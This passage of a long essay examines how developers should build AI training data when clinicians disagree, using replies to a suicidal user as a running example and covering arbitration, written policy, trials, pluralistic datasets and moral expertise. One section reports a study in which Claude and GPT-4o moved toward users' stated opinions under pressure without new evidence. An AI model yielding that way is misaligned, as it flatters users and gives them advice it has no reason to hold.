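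Llama's answer was yes for 22% of the pairs and Gemma's was yes for 94%, so Llama scored better against the strict arbiter's labels and Gemma scored better against the more lenient second annotator's. A developer who used the final labels to choose a model would in effect be selecting for the arbiter's strictness.

Readers of most legal datasets could not check for this. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how the creators of legal datasets handle disagreement and found that they had all removed every trace of it from the data. Their papers often gave little detail on how they had reached the final labels. Floro and colleagues are more open, since they report results against each annotator's labels as well as the final ones.

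High agreement after arbitration can also be misleading. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports that agreement between annotators rose with each round of revision, and one of its comparisons used labels that an arbiter had corrected. But annotators contradicted themselves when they labelled the same text twice, and the researchers concluded that many provisions had several valid readings. An arbiter can choose one of those readings for consistency, but the others remain valid.

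Removing the dispute also removes the arguments, which can be useful. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports a study in which ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists received feedback on difficult cases. Seeing the specialists' discussions helped them understand the reasons for a diagnosis better than feedback on their own mistakes alone did. A developer could include the arbiter's reasons in a demonstration, and the Anthropic experiments on ethical scenarios suggest that a model learns more from answers that include explanations.

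#### If a senior clinician decides

Now suppose that two clinicians, drawn at random from a profession split 50, 30 and 20 percent between the approaches of A, B and C, answer each message from a distressed user. If they take the same approach, the developer keeps it. Otherwise a senior clinician writes the reply. If w is the share of the profession that takes each approach, the arbiter's own approach s ends up with a share of

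$$1 - \sum_{j \neq s} w_j^2$$

because another approach survives only when both clinicians happen to share it.

| The arbiter thinks like | A: refer at once | B: keep talking | C: state that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| B | 25% | 71% | 4% |
| C | 25% | 9% | 66% |

If the developer appointed an arbiter who thinks like C, the least common approach would make up two-thirds of the dataset. The model would mostly learn C's priorities about suicidal users, which 80% of the profession does not share. It would also learn them inconsistently, because the arbiter never reviews messages on which two clinicians happened to agree. Sending every message of this kind to the arbiter would remove the remaining conflict, but the developer would then be relying on a single expert.

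Arbitration is easier to defend when the arbiter knows something that the others do not. A retina specialist, for example, can identify lesions that an optometrist may miss. It is less clear that a senior psychiatrist knows anything about balancing a patient's safety against the patient's wishes that would justify overruling a colleague.

### Written policy

A company can also settle disputes before any expert sees a message, by writing down how the model should behave. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what makes a conversation sensitive and what ideal and undesired responses look like. It used them to teach the model and to measure the results. The guides build on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In 2025 the company revised the Model Spec to say, among other things, that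 a model should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

Clinicians wrote and rated responses, and also reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies. But in the five-step process OpenAI describes, the company defines the problem and starts to measure it before asking outside experts to validate its approach. OpenAI describes no way for the clinicians to overrule it, so the company has the final say whenever they disagree with it or with one another.

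OpenAI also tests its models against its own policy. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses complied with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures measure how closely the models follow the policy, but not how many clinicians would have written the same one. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to compare responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They therefore seem to approve of the general direction, even though they often disagreed about individual responses.

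A written policy can leave the hardest question open. OpenAI says it taught the model to guide people towards professional care "when appropriate", but A and B disagree about when that is. If the detailed guides do not define it, the person writing or grading each reply has to decide, and the same disagreement recurs unnoticed. A precise rule avoids this but will sometimes be wrong for an unusual user.

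Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its ethical advice to better fit Anthropic's constitution, which served as a kind of arbiter. In a dataset written by ethicists, a step like this would replace an ethicist's view wherever it conflicted with the constitution. Claude would also have to interpret the constitution, so the result would depend on Claude's reading as well as Anthropic's wording.

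#### If the company writes the rule

OpenAI trains its models to respond safely to suicidal users, including by directing them to crisis helplines. A rule that every such reply must name a helpline would favour A but could still leave room for B's approach. One of OpenAI's sample replies, to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, shows how a company might combine the two. It mentions a US crisis line, then invites the user to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening. B might still object, as with any blended reply, that seeing the number could be enough to drive the user away.

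If the rule applies to all 100 demonstrations, the model will learn the company's priorities and apply them consistently, even if most of the writers disagree. The company can justify the rule on clinical grounds, but it may also have non-clinical reasons, such as legal liability. If it publishes the rule, critics can at least challenge it, just as they can challenge a published choice of expert.

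Policies also change more easily than professions do. OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and measurements will evolve and that future results may not be comparable with past ones. If a developer adds new demonstrations after a policy change but keeps the old ones, the dataset will again contain conflicting answers, this time from two versions of the same policy.

### When a test or an outcome should decide

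An arbiter is unnecessary when experts disagree about a fact that someone can measure more reliably. In diagnosing macular oedema, for example, the specialists argued about how close to the centre of the retina fatty deposits had to be to count, but they were using the deposits only as a proxy for swelling. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that a proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic photographs or an OCT scan, which images the retina in cross-section. If a scan showed swelling where the panel had unanimously found none, the developer should use the scan's result.

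Sleep stages have no equivalent test. In their study of 30 disputed windows, Schaekermann and colleagues cite the view that the true stage is unknown and that researchers can only approximate it by combining experts' opinions. They also suspect that parts of the brain can be in different stages at the same time. Some windows may therefore have no single correct stage, though discussion can still give them consistent labels.

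Even a perfect test would not settle how cautious a system should be. Krause and colleagues set their model to catch as much disease as possible. When the model's grade differed from the panel's by two or more steps, the model's was too high in 53 cases and too low in only three. A scan can show which patients have swelling, but doctors still have to decide how many unnecessary referrals to accept to avoid missing one patient.

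For the distressed user, the best available test would be a trial that randomly assigned users to A's or B's approach. Suppose A's approach gets 60% of users to accept help and B's gets 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.6 - 0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

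users. A large company could find that many quickly. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 of them each week. A trial that counted deaths instead would have to be far larger, because deaths are much rarer.

The harder problem is finding out what happened to people after they closed the chat. A developer can easily record whether a user clicked a hotline link, but that measure would favour A, and recording how long the user kept talking would favour B. Whether the user was safe a month later is a much better measure, but it would require consent to follow-up, which many people in a crisis might refuse. If the clinicians chose a measure merely because it was convenient, the trial would produce a precise result without answering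 their question.

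## Keeping the disagreement in the dataset

When no test, arbiter or policy can settle a dispute between experts, a developer can keep the disagreement in the dataset and label it, so that the model can learn what divides them. Without labels, the model would only learn to give each kind of reply about as often as it appears in the data. Jafari and colleagues, in whose study three psychiatrists often disagreed about AI replies, recommend methods that preserve expert disagreement rather than turn it into a consensus. But they did not train a model this way, and most of the evidence on such training comes from surveys and multiple-choice questions rather than expert-written answers.

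### Three kinds of pluralism

What to record about a disagreement depends on what the model should do with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the full range of reasonable answers; under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts a particular view on request; and under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as some reference population would. *VITAL* (2025), a health benchmark, covers all three, but 15,340 of its 18,846 items concern adopting a requested view.

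Four dataset designs serve these goals in different ways. The table applies each to the user who would rather not be here and does not want a hotline.

| Design | What the dataset holds for this message | What the model would tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers, with frameworks recorded | Replies by A, B and C, each with a note of its author's priorities | Vary at random, unless training includes the notes |
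| Answers conditioned on a framework | The same replies, with the priorities written into the prompt | Follow whichever approach the prompt requests |
| One answer that sets out the disagreement | A reply explaining what divides the clinicians | Describe the options to every user |
| Soft labels or a chosen jury | Shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, or a model of each clinician's votes | Match the shares, or follow the jury's verdict |

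### Several answers, with each author's framework recorded

To build this kind of dataset, a developer sends each prompt to several experts, who answer without seeing one another's replies. Each expert also states the priorities behind the reply. The developer then stores all three parts together,

$$D = \{(x_i, a_i, y_i)\}$$

where x is the prompt, y the reply and a the framework of the expert who wrote it.

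Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) collected several expert answers per prompt for *WHBench*, which is a benchmark, not a training dataset. Four to six experts independently answered each of 47 questions about women's health, such as whether to continue hormone therapy beyond nine years. They gave an average of 4.5 answers per question, or about 210 in total, and the answers averaged 94 words.

Maurya and colleagues give all of these expert answers to an AI judge, which uses them as references when it scores a model's answer. They do not measure how the experts' answers differ. The kappa they report, 0.238, measures agreement between two AI judges on whether models' answers were correct, partially correct or incorrect, not agreement among the experts.

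Another researcher could compare the experts' released answers, but some disagreements would reflect differences in knowledge rather than in framework. The panel included gynaecologists, fertility nurses, and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. Twelve of the questions target factual errors or outdated guidelines. If two experts give different thyroid thresholds for early pregnancy, one may be out of date.

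Recording who wrote each answer matters because totals do not show which views belong together in an expert's framework. Suppose half of all clinicians would refer the distressed user at once, and half would override a patient's wishes and warn the family about a relapse. The percentages would be the same whether the same safety-minded clinicians held both views or the two groups barely overlapped. As Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares. Once a developer discards the raters' identities, nobody can recover the true mixture.

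According to *REALM* (2026), most fine-tuning pipelines nonetheless discard this information by taking a majority vote before training. *REALM* proposes a method that keeps each annotator's identity but uses it to estimate expertise. The method could therefore wrongly rate a clinician with a minority framework as less competent, as the Dawid–Skene model can.

Keeping a record of the disagreement lets the developer check whose views dominate the dataset and rebuild it with different proportions, without going back to the experts. It does not by itself change what the model learns, because training may still use only the prompt and the reply.

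### Answers conditioned on a stated framework

In a conditioned dataset, the developer writes the framework into the prompt, for example as an instruction from the organisation that runs the service: "Keep the user talking before you suggest a referral." B's reply follows. The same message also appears with A's instruction and reply, and with C's. The loss is then lowest when

$$\pi(y \mid x, a) = p_a(y \mid x)$$

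where p_a is the probability that an expert with framework a would write reply y. The experts' shares of the dataset have dropped out of the formula, so A's 50 replies do not outvote B's 30 when the prompt requests B's approach. A framework with only a few examples may still be harder to learn.

The developer also has to decide what the model should do when a prompt names no framework. Removing the framework instruction from a random selection of examples would teach the model to reproduce the original mix of approaches in that case. Removing it only from some of A's examples would make A's approach the default while keeping the others available.

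The instruction should state the expert's reasons as well as the approach. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can become stereotypes. A label such as "engagement-centred" might teach the model a caricature of B that asks everyone a question regardless of what they have written.

#### How well models learn to adopt a view

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained two small models to answer from a stated perspective. In one task, the model classified whether a value, such as the right to life, supported the action in a scenario, opposed it or did neither. In the other, it predicted a demographic group's most common answer to a survey question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

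| Method | Llama 3 8B, values | Qwen2.5 7B, values | Llama 3 8B, surveys | Qwen2.5 7B, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written reasons and answers | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning worked best, but it rewarded the model for matching an answer key, and no such key exists for a reply to a suicidal user. The fine-tuning figures are therefore a better guide to what demonstrations might achieve, though they may matter less for stronger models, since the larger GPT-4.1 reached 76.5% on the values task without extra training.

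Correct answers also do not prove that a model is reasoning from the requested view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely models follow the decision processes of different organisations. In one domain, models that differed greatly on this measure were about equally accurate, so testing only their answers would not have shown which values they were applying.

Imitation may have a similar weakness in therapy. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small Llama model on AI-generated transcripts of acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. According to an AI judge, the model followed the therapy more faithfully when trained with a preference-based method than with plain fine-tuning. Tahir suggests that the preference method taught the therapy's process, while fine-tuning taught its content. A model trained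 only on B's replies might likewise pick up B's phrases without learning when to use them.

### How training on one view weakens the others

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give reasons to doubt that a model trained only on A's replies will still take B's approach when asked. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two options expressing opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one value or the other, then tested them on new questions.

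Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly every question that did not specify a view. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. As training continued, the models increasingly chose that side even when the prompt told them to follow the opposite value. Both effects also appeared with preference-based training. In free-form answers, the ability to switch sides declined later, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

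In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. The researchers gave the collapsed Llama models further training on this skill alone, using questions that described a value and asked which of two answers expressed it. After a few updates, their ability to identify and follow either value rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and they largely kept their trained default. Some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the two kinds of question.

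A developer could copy this by using A's replies as the default and adding exercises in which the model compares replies by A and B and identifies which one puts engagement first. This may be less necessary than the experiment suggests, because a few hundred clinical replies in a large, varied dataset would affect a model much less than training only on one side of a question.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt to information in the prompt, and proposes a different post-training method. Models trained with this method had a lower loss than pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but their accuracy was higher in only three and lower in two. The method seems to have improved the probabilities the models assigned more than the answers they chose, which is more useful for matching a population than for following one expert.

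### A single answer that sets out the disagreement

A writer can also explain the disagreement in the reply. The writer collects the experts' answers, groups them by approach, removes any approach that is wrong or unsafe, and describes the rest with the reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers can add further restrictions, such as requiring answers to be safe.

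Suppose a trainee counsellor asks how to respond to someone who refuses a hotline. A demonstration could explain that some clinicians refer the person immediately because they consider missing an emergency the worst mistake, while others first ask about past experiences because a person who feels dismissed may leave. It could also explain which facts would lead the two groups to agree. A reply that blended the two approaches would give the trainee none of these reasons.

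An answer that presents several perspectives is useful to people who have time to weigh them. An earlier system produced such answers by combining the output of models for different communities, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to do it.

### Soft labels and juries

A soft label divides the weight among the options instead of assigning it all to one. Replies are text, so to use soft labels the developer has to either group the replies by approach or ask experts to rate a fixed set of options.

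Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used ratings. Eight psychiatric clinicians judged the five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, scoring every answer from 0 to 100 for how valid it was. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons between pairs of answers and estimated a strength β for each answer, allowing for differences between raters in strictness. The share of answer i is then

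$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}}$$

Strengths of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 for the approaches of A, B and C would give shares of about 50%, 30% and 20%.

Lamparth and colleagues kept questions on which the clinicians had low agreement, to capture ambiguity. But most questions had one or two answers that broke clinical procedure or contained factual errors. One expert identified these answers and the researchers set their shares to zero, so an arbiter still decided which disagreements were legitimate.

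The researchers built the set for evaluation. Soft labels may add little to training, because the loss for a soft label of 50, 30 and 20 percent equals the average loss over 100 separate labels in the same proportions. A model therefore learns the same mixture from either.

#### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) objected that a soft label shows how many raters disagree, but not who they are or why. They instead train a model on a dataset that records who gave each label, so that it learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws raters to fill the seats, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict.

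Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to choose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members implied by the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

A developer could appoint two clinicians of each kind to a virtual jury and have it score candidate replies. The jury would still return one verdict, so the demonstrations it selected would not contain the disagreement. But the developer could see which jurors dissented and change the jury's makeup without collecting new ratings.

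#### Protecting the shares during later training

Training on rewards can wipe out whatever shares the demonstrations taught. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target distribution, q, to that stage. In their analysis, the best share for approach s is then

$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{1-\alpha} \, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where p_R is the share that rewards alone would produce, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the target counts. Suppose rewards alone would produce 98% A, 1% B and 1% C, and the target is 50, 30 and 20. With an α of 0.5, the result is about 88%, 7% and 6%. With 0.8, it is 69%, 18% and 13%. In two preliminary tests with a small Llama model, the method moved its answers closer to the target on one cultural value while rewards pushed it to one side of another.

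A crisis service should probably avoid this result, because a person's care should not depend on a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Matching the shares makes more sense for a researcher who wants to simulate how a group of clinicians would divide.

### Objections

A person in crisis needs a clear course of action and has little use for a summary of a professional debate. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) points out that the first response in crisis counselling is sometimes the only opportunity to establish safety. This is a strong reason not to describe the disagreement to a distressed user. The dataset can still keep the clinicians' frameworks, because a model trained on conditioned answers offers the user only one approach. Nor does the point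 favour A over B, since A would use the one chance to give the number and B would use it to stop the user from leaving.

Presenting views side by side can also make a weak one seem stronger than it is. If 95 out of 100 clinicians reject an approach, a reply that gives it equal space is misleading. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so. The developer would also need to know how many clinicians hold each view, because the split of 50, 30 and 20 counts only demonstrations. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends identifying whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. The range of replies that American psychiatrists consider reasonable may differ from the range their patients would accept.

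If users can choose a framework, they may pick the expert who already agrees with them. The distressed user does not want a hotline, so they would choose B. Halpern and colleagues would offer only a few options. They train a small set of reward models so that, for any two replies, the share of models that score one higher is close to the share of raters who prefer it. The number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters, and the developer can remove extreme models with a limited loss of accuracy. They argue that a few broad options carry less risk of an echo chamber than a model tailored to each user. A crisis service could also choose the framework for the user.

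More writers cost more, but only contested prompts need several answers. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are contested, raising those from one answer each to 4.5, the average that Maurya and colleagues collected from volunteers, would add 175 answers, or 17.5%. Asking the existing writers to state their priorities would cost very little.

### Marking the limits of a view

Without the menu of frameworks, a model could still tell users what they already believe. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can express many views across its users while agreeing with each of them, so that no user encounters disagreement. They want a model to mark the limits of a view (scoping), point out conflicts with other reasonable views (signalling), and change its position only for a reason (repair).

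One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o on 100. In each, the user asked for advice while expressing an opinion, then pressed the point without offering new evidence. Claude moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81.4%. Claude noted the limits of a view in 24.7% of its first replies but only 11.6% of its second replies.

When Claude changed its position, coders classed 49.1% of the changes as giving in to pressure and 18.4% as principled. The first figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because Vishwarupe and colleagues told the coders to choose that category when the reason was unclear. They nonetheless treat it as a lower bound. Both models are more than a year old.

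The results suggest that some demonstrations should include a second turn. If the distressed user only repeats that they don't want a hotline, A should keep the same advice in the second reply and explain why. If the user adds that a friend has come to stay the night, A might reasonably change the advice and should give the friend's presence as the reason.

C's usual disclaimer would not have counted as scoping in this study, because the coders ignored standard phrases such as "I'm an AI". The model had to mark the limits of the view it gave. B could do this in one sentence: "Some counsellors would give you a number straight away, but I'd like to hear what happened last time." This is short enough for someone in distress, and it acknowledges the disagreement without asking the user to resolve it.

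### Which disagreements to keep

A disagreement belongs in the dataset if it persists after the experts have the same facts and have corrected their mistakes. An incorrect dose doesn't qualify, nor does a reply that its author would reverse next month. The next step is to rule out missing information, since physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's data disagreed much more often when a prompt lacked context. They also disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgment, although this explained only about 1% of the variation.

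To find out whether experts disagree because the prompt lacks information or because they use different frameworks, a developer can add a fact to the prompt and have them answer again. The table shows invented but plausible results for the distressed user.

| Fact added to the message | What the clinicians might do | What to put in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| "Here" means a family dinner | None treats it as an emergency | One kind of reply |
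| The user has a plan and the means to carry it out | All refer the user at once | One kind of reply |
| The user has no plan, and a friend is in the room | A still refers early, B keeps talking, C states fewer limits | Several replies, with their frameworks |
| The user has no plan, and their last hotline call went badly | A offers another kind of crisis help, B asks about the call | Several replies, with their frameworks |

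In the first two rows, the clinicians agree once they know the fact, so recording their frameworks would only teach the model distinctions that make no difference. In the other two, the clinicians know the same things and still want different replies, so the model could learn from their disagreement if the dataset were conditioned.

The original message should stay in the dataset too, because real users will send it without any of these facts. A demonstration could respond by asking for the one that matters most, such as whether the user has a plan. This isn't neutral, because asking before referring is close to what B wanted, and A might accept it only if the same reply also gave a crisis line number. Unless the organisation running the service has specified a framework, the developer still has to choose between A's and B's for this message.

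## Which experts have a claim to decide

An expert might have a claim to choose between A's and B's approaches because they know better what will happen after each reply, or because they are entitled to decide what matters when a reply helps in one way and harms in another. Peter Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes how Bertrand Russell separated questions about what will happen from questions about what matters. In Russell's view, someone who takes an end as given, such as the greatest happiness, can investigate scientifically whether capital punishment promotes it, but the findings will guide only people who accept that end.

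### Predictions and priorities

Suppose r₀ is the probability that the distressed user comes to serious harm if the reply holds back the referral, and r₁ is the probability if it refers them at once. H is how bad the harm would be, and R is how bad it is to override the user's request. An immediate referral is worthwhile if

$$(r_0 - r_1)\,H > R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_0 - r_1 > \frac{R}{H}$$

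Clinical experience can improve the estimate of r₀ − r₁. It does not determine R/H, which depends on how much a refusal should count.

Suppose A and B agree that an immediate referral would lower the risk from 20 to 15 in 10,000. A considers the harm 10,000 times as bad as overriding the request, so A refers whenever doing so would lower the risk by more than 1 in 10,000. B considers the harm 1,000 times as bad, so B refers only when the risk would fall by more than 10 in 10,000, and here keeps the user talking. A and B write incompatible replies even though they expect the same results.

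In the running example, however, B's main reason is a prediction that someone who feels brushed off will close the chat. If B is right and a referral raises the risk, A should withhold it too, even if A gives the refusal no weight. A developer can find out which kind of dispute this is by asking each clinician for both probabilities and what they would write if their colleague's figures were correct. If B would refer the user given A's figures, they disagree only about a prediction, and a trial could settle it.

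C's disclaimer also involves both questions. A trial could show whether users trust a reply less when it states that it comes from an AI, but not whether honesty requires the disclaimer anyway.

Clinicians have only a modest claim to predict suicide risk well, since the meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found their judgment only marginally better than chance. A clinician who has treated hundreds of people after a crisis may still know something useful about priorities, such as how many were later glad that somebody ignored their refusal. But this is evidence about what patients want, so it supports giving weight to patients' priorities rather than the clinician's.

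The formula also rests on a disputed moral judgment that a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal. Someone who thinks an adult's refusal should be final would reject the formula, and no clinical evidence could prove them wrong.

### Whether anyone is an expert on what matters

If knowledge could justify authority over priorities, experts in ethics would be the obvious people to ask. But several leading twentieth-century philosophers doubted that philosophers could offer such guidance. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that ethical theory no more helps people act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps them play golf.

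In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) argued that moral expertise is possible. He was responding partly to Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong was a matter of caring rather than expertise, because people can stop caring about the difference but cannot forget it. Singer replied that people who care can still be unsure what to do when their values conflict. For example, if a wealthy man overpays you, you may have to choose between being honest with him and giving the money to famine relief.

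According to *Moral Experts*, a person resolving such a conflict has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. Someone familiar with moral concepts and arguments who has plenty of time should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks both.

This supports a narrower authority for ethicists than a dataset builder might want. In the dispute about hotlines, clinicians are better placed than ethicists to gather the information. Ethicists' training helps most with combining facts and a moral position, but someone still has to supply the position. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the order in which dilemmas are presented give little reason to expect philosophers to be less biased than other people.

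In a later lecture, Singer describes much of his work as showing that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they do not condemn someone who fails to save a child in a developing country at a comparable cost. Singer accepts that this argument only leaves people a choice, because they could avoid his conclusion by deciding that it is not wrong to let the child drown. An ethicist could similarly ask clinician A why a patient may refuse antidepressants but not a hotline number. A would have to find a relevant difference or change one of the positions, but consistency alone would not determine which one.

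#### Identifying a moral expert

Even if some people judge priorities better than others, a developer still has to find them. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If such facts exist, deferring to someone who knows them should be as ordinary as deferring to an engineer, yet many people find it odd to adopt a moral view solely on an expert's word.

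One explanation, associated with McGrath, is that there is no independent way to check who the moral experts are. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but people can check a moral adviser's verdicts only against their own moral judgment, so those who most need an adviser are the least able to choose one. A screening test for ethicists would have the same weakness as OpenAI's test for the InstructGPT contractors.

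*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems odd because it usually resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed as you are to judge a question. Deferring to a peer is suspicious on any subject, so on this account moral expertise may still be possible. However, the account does not help a developer recognise a moral expert.

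A developer can partly check candidates' expertise without deciding which conclusion is correct, by testing whether they know the relevant facts, notice contradictions and can state an opponent's argument fairly. Singer points out that philosophers grade students' essays on their arguments rather than on whether the grader agrees. The MoReBench essays suggest that such grading can work. These checks can exclude poor reasoners, but two experts who disagree might both pass.

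### What to believe when equally good judges disagree

Philosophers separately debate how peers should respond when they discover they disagree. The conciliatory side holds that each should move towards the other's view. In David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident, because neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake.

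Adam Elga generalized this idea the same year. Before working on the problem, you should ask how likely you are to be right if you and your friend disagree. If your friend is your peer, you are no more likely to be right than they are, and the disagreement alone should not change that.

Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast position, arguing that what a person should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what. If only one of two peers has read the evidence correctly, that peer may reasonably remain more confident. If the original evidence didn't count, two people who had both misjudged it could make their beliefs reasonable just by compromising. Kelly's later work allows that a peer's opinion is also evidence, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

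The debate concerns people who can each judge the question. Its advice has to change for a dataset builder without clinical training, who has no clinical judgment to defend or revise. Under a conciliatory approach, a builder with no reason to trust one clinician more than the other should give their predictions equal weight. Suppose clinician A estimates that a referral lowers the risk by 5 in 10,000, and clinician B estimates that it raises the risk by 1 in 10,000. The average is a fall of 2 in 10,000, which is enough to justify referral on A's priorities but not on B's, so the builder still has to choose between their priorities.

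Under Kelly's position, the builder would examine the evidence behind each estimate. The builder could ask both clinicians which studies and cases they relied on, then pay someone else with clinical training to check that evidence. The builder would also have a reason not to require agreement before accepting a reply, because the clinician who gives way may be the one who read the evidence correctly.

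Both approaches work less well for priorities. Elga argues that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions as well. Each therefore thinks the other is often wrong about such matters and doesn't consider the other a peer. A and B might similarly disagree about confidentiality and compulsory treatment as well as hotlines. Each could then decline to treat the other as an equally good judge, and the builder has no neutral way to rank them.

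Some philosophers think disagreement among experts threatens the idea of moral knowledge. Singh considers the lack of consensus among experts, which is harder to explain by ignorance or bias than disagreement among laypeople is. McGrath also argues from disagreement that beliefs about controversial moral issues do not amount to knowledge. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that the key premise of that argument lacks support and is probably false. A developer cannot wait for philosophers to settle this, since the model will answer the distressed user either way.

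### The profession and the developer

A developer who does not want to rely on individual clinicians could follow the profession's guidelines. The panels that write them can review more evidence than any one clinician is likely to read, and can revise their advice when the evidence changes. But a recommendation to refer everyone at acute risk combines a prediction about what referral achieves with a decision about how much a patient's refusal counts. Patients have good reason to trust the profession's prediction, but they never asked it to decide how much their refusal should count.

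Defenders of guidelines can reply that panels can separate judgments about the evidence from judgments about what to recommend. Under GRADE, a widely used system for developing guidelines, panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, and are supposed to consider patients' values. This answers much of the objection if the panel consults patients. A developer would still have to adapt the panel's recommendations, because a clinician can usually examine the patient and arrange a follow-up, while an AI answering a stranger often can't.

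The developer has a different claim, since it builds the product and already makes the final decision. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this when they listed OpenAI's own researchers among the people InstructGPT was aligned to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) both defend written principles partly because the public can understand and criticise them.

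Publishing a priority doesn't give a company the right to set it. A company usually knows less about suicide than clinicians do, and it has a financial interest in avoiding lawsuits and keeping users. The best argument for letting the company decide is that somebody has to answer for the product, and regulators and courts can hold a company responsible for its model far more easily than they could a loose panel of experts. That is a good reason for the company to approve the final dataset, but being responsible wouldn't make its view of a user's refusal any better informed.

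### The public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It describes one of two large public consultations. The other, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
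|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US |
| What they judged | Short statements about how an AI should behave | Four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| What they contributed | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Rankings, reasons and rubric items |
| Who settled the result | Researchers, using a formula and some editing | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
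| Overlap with the company's own rules | About half of the concepts in Anthropic's constitution | About 80% agreement with an AI model applying the Model Spec |

#### Voting on a constitution

Huang and colleagues started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not implement, 275 statements remained.

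An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group g would agree:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

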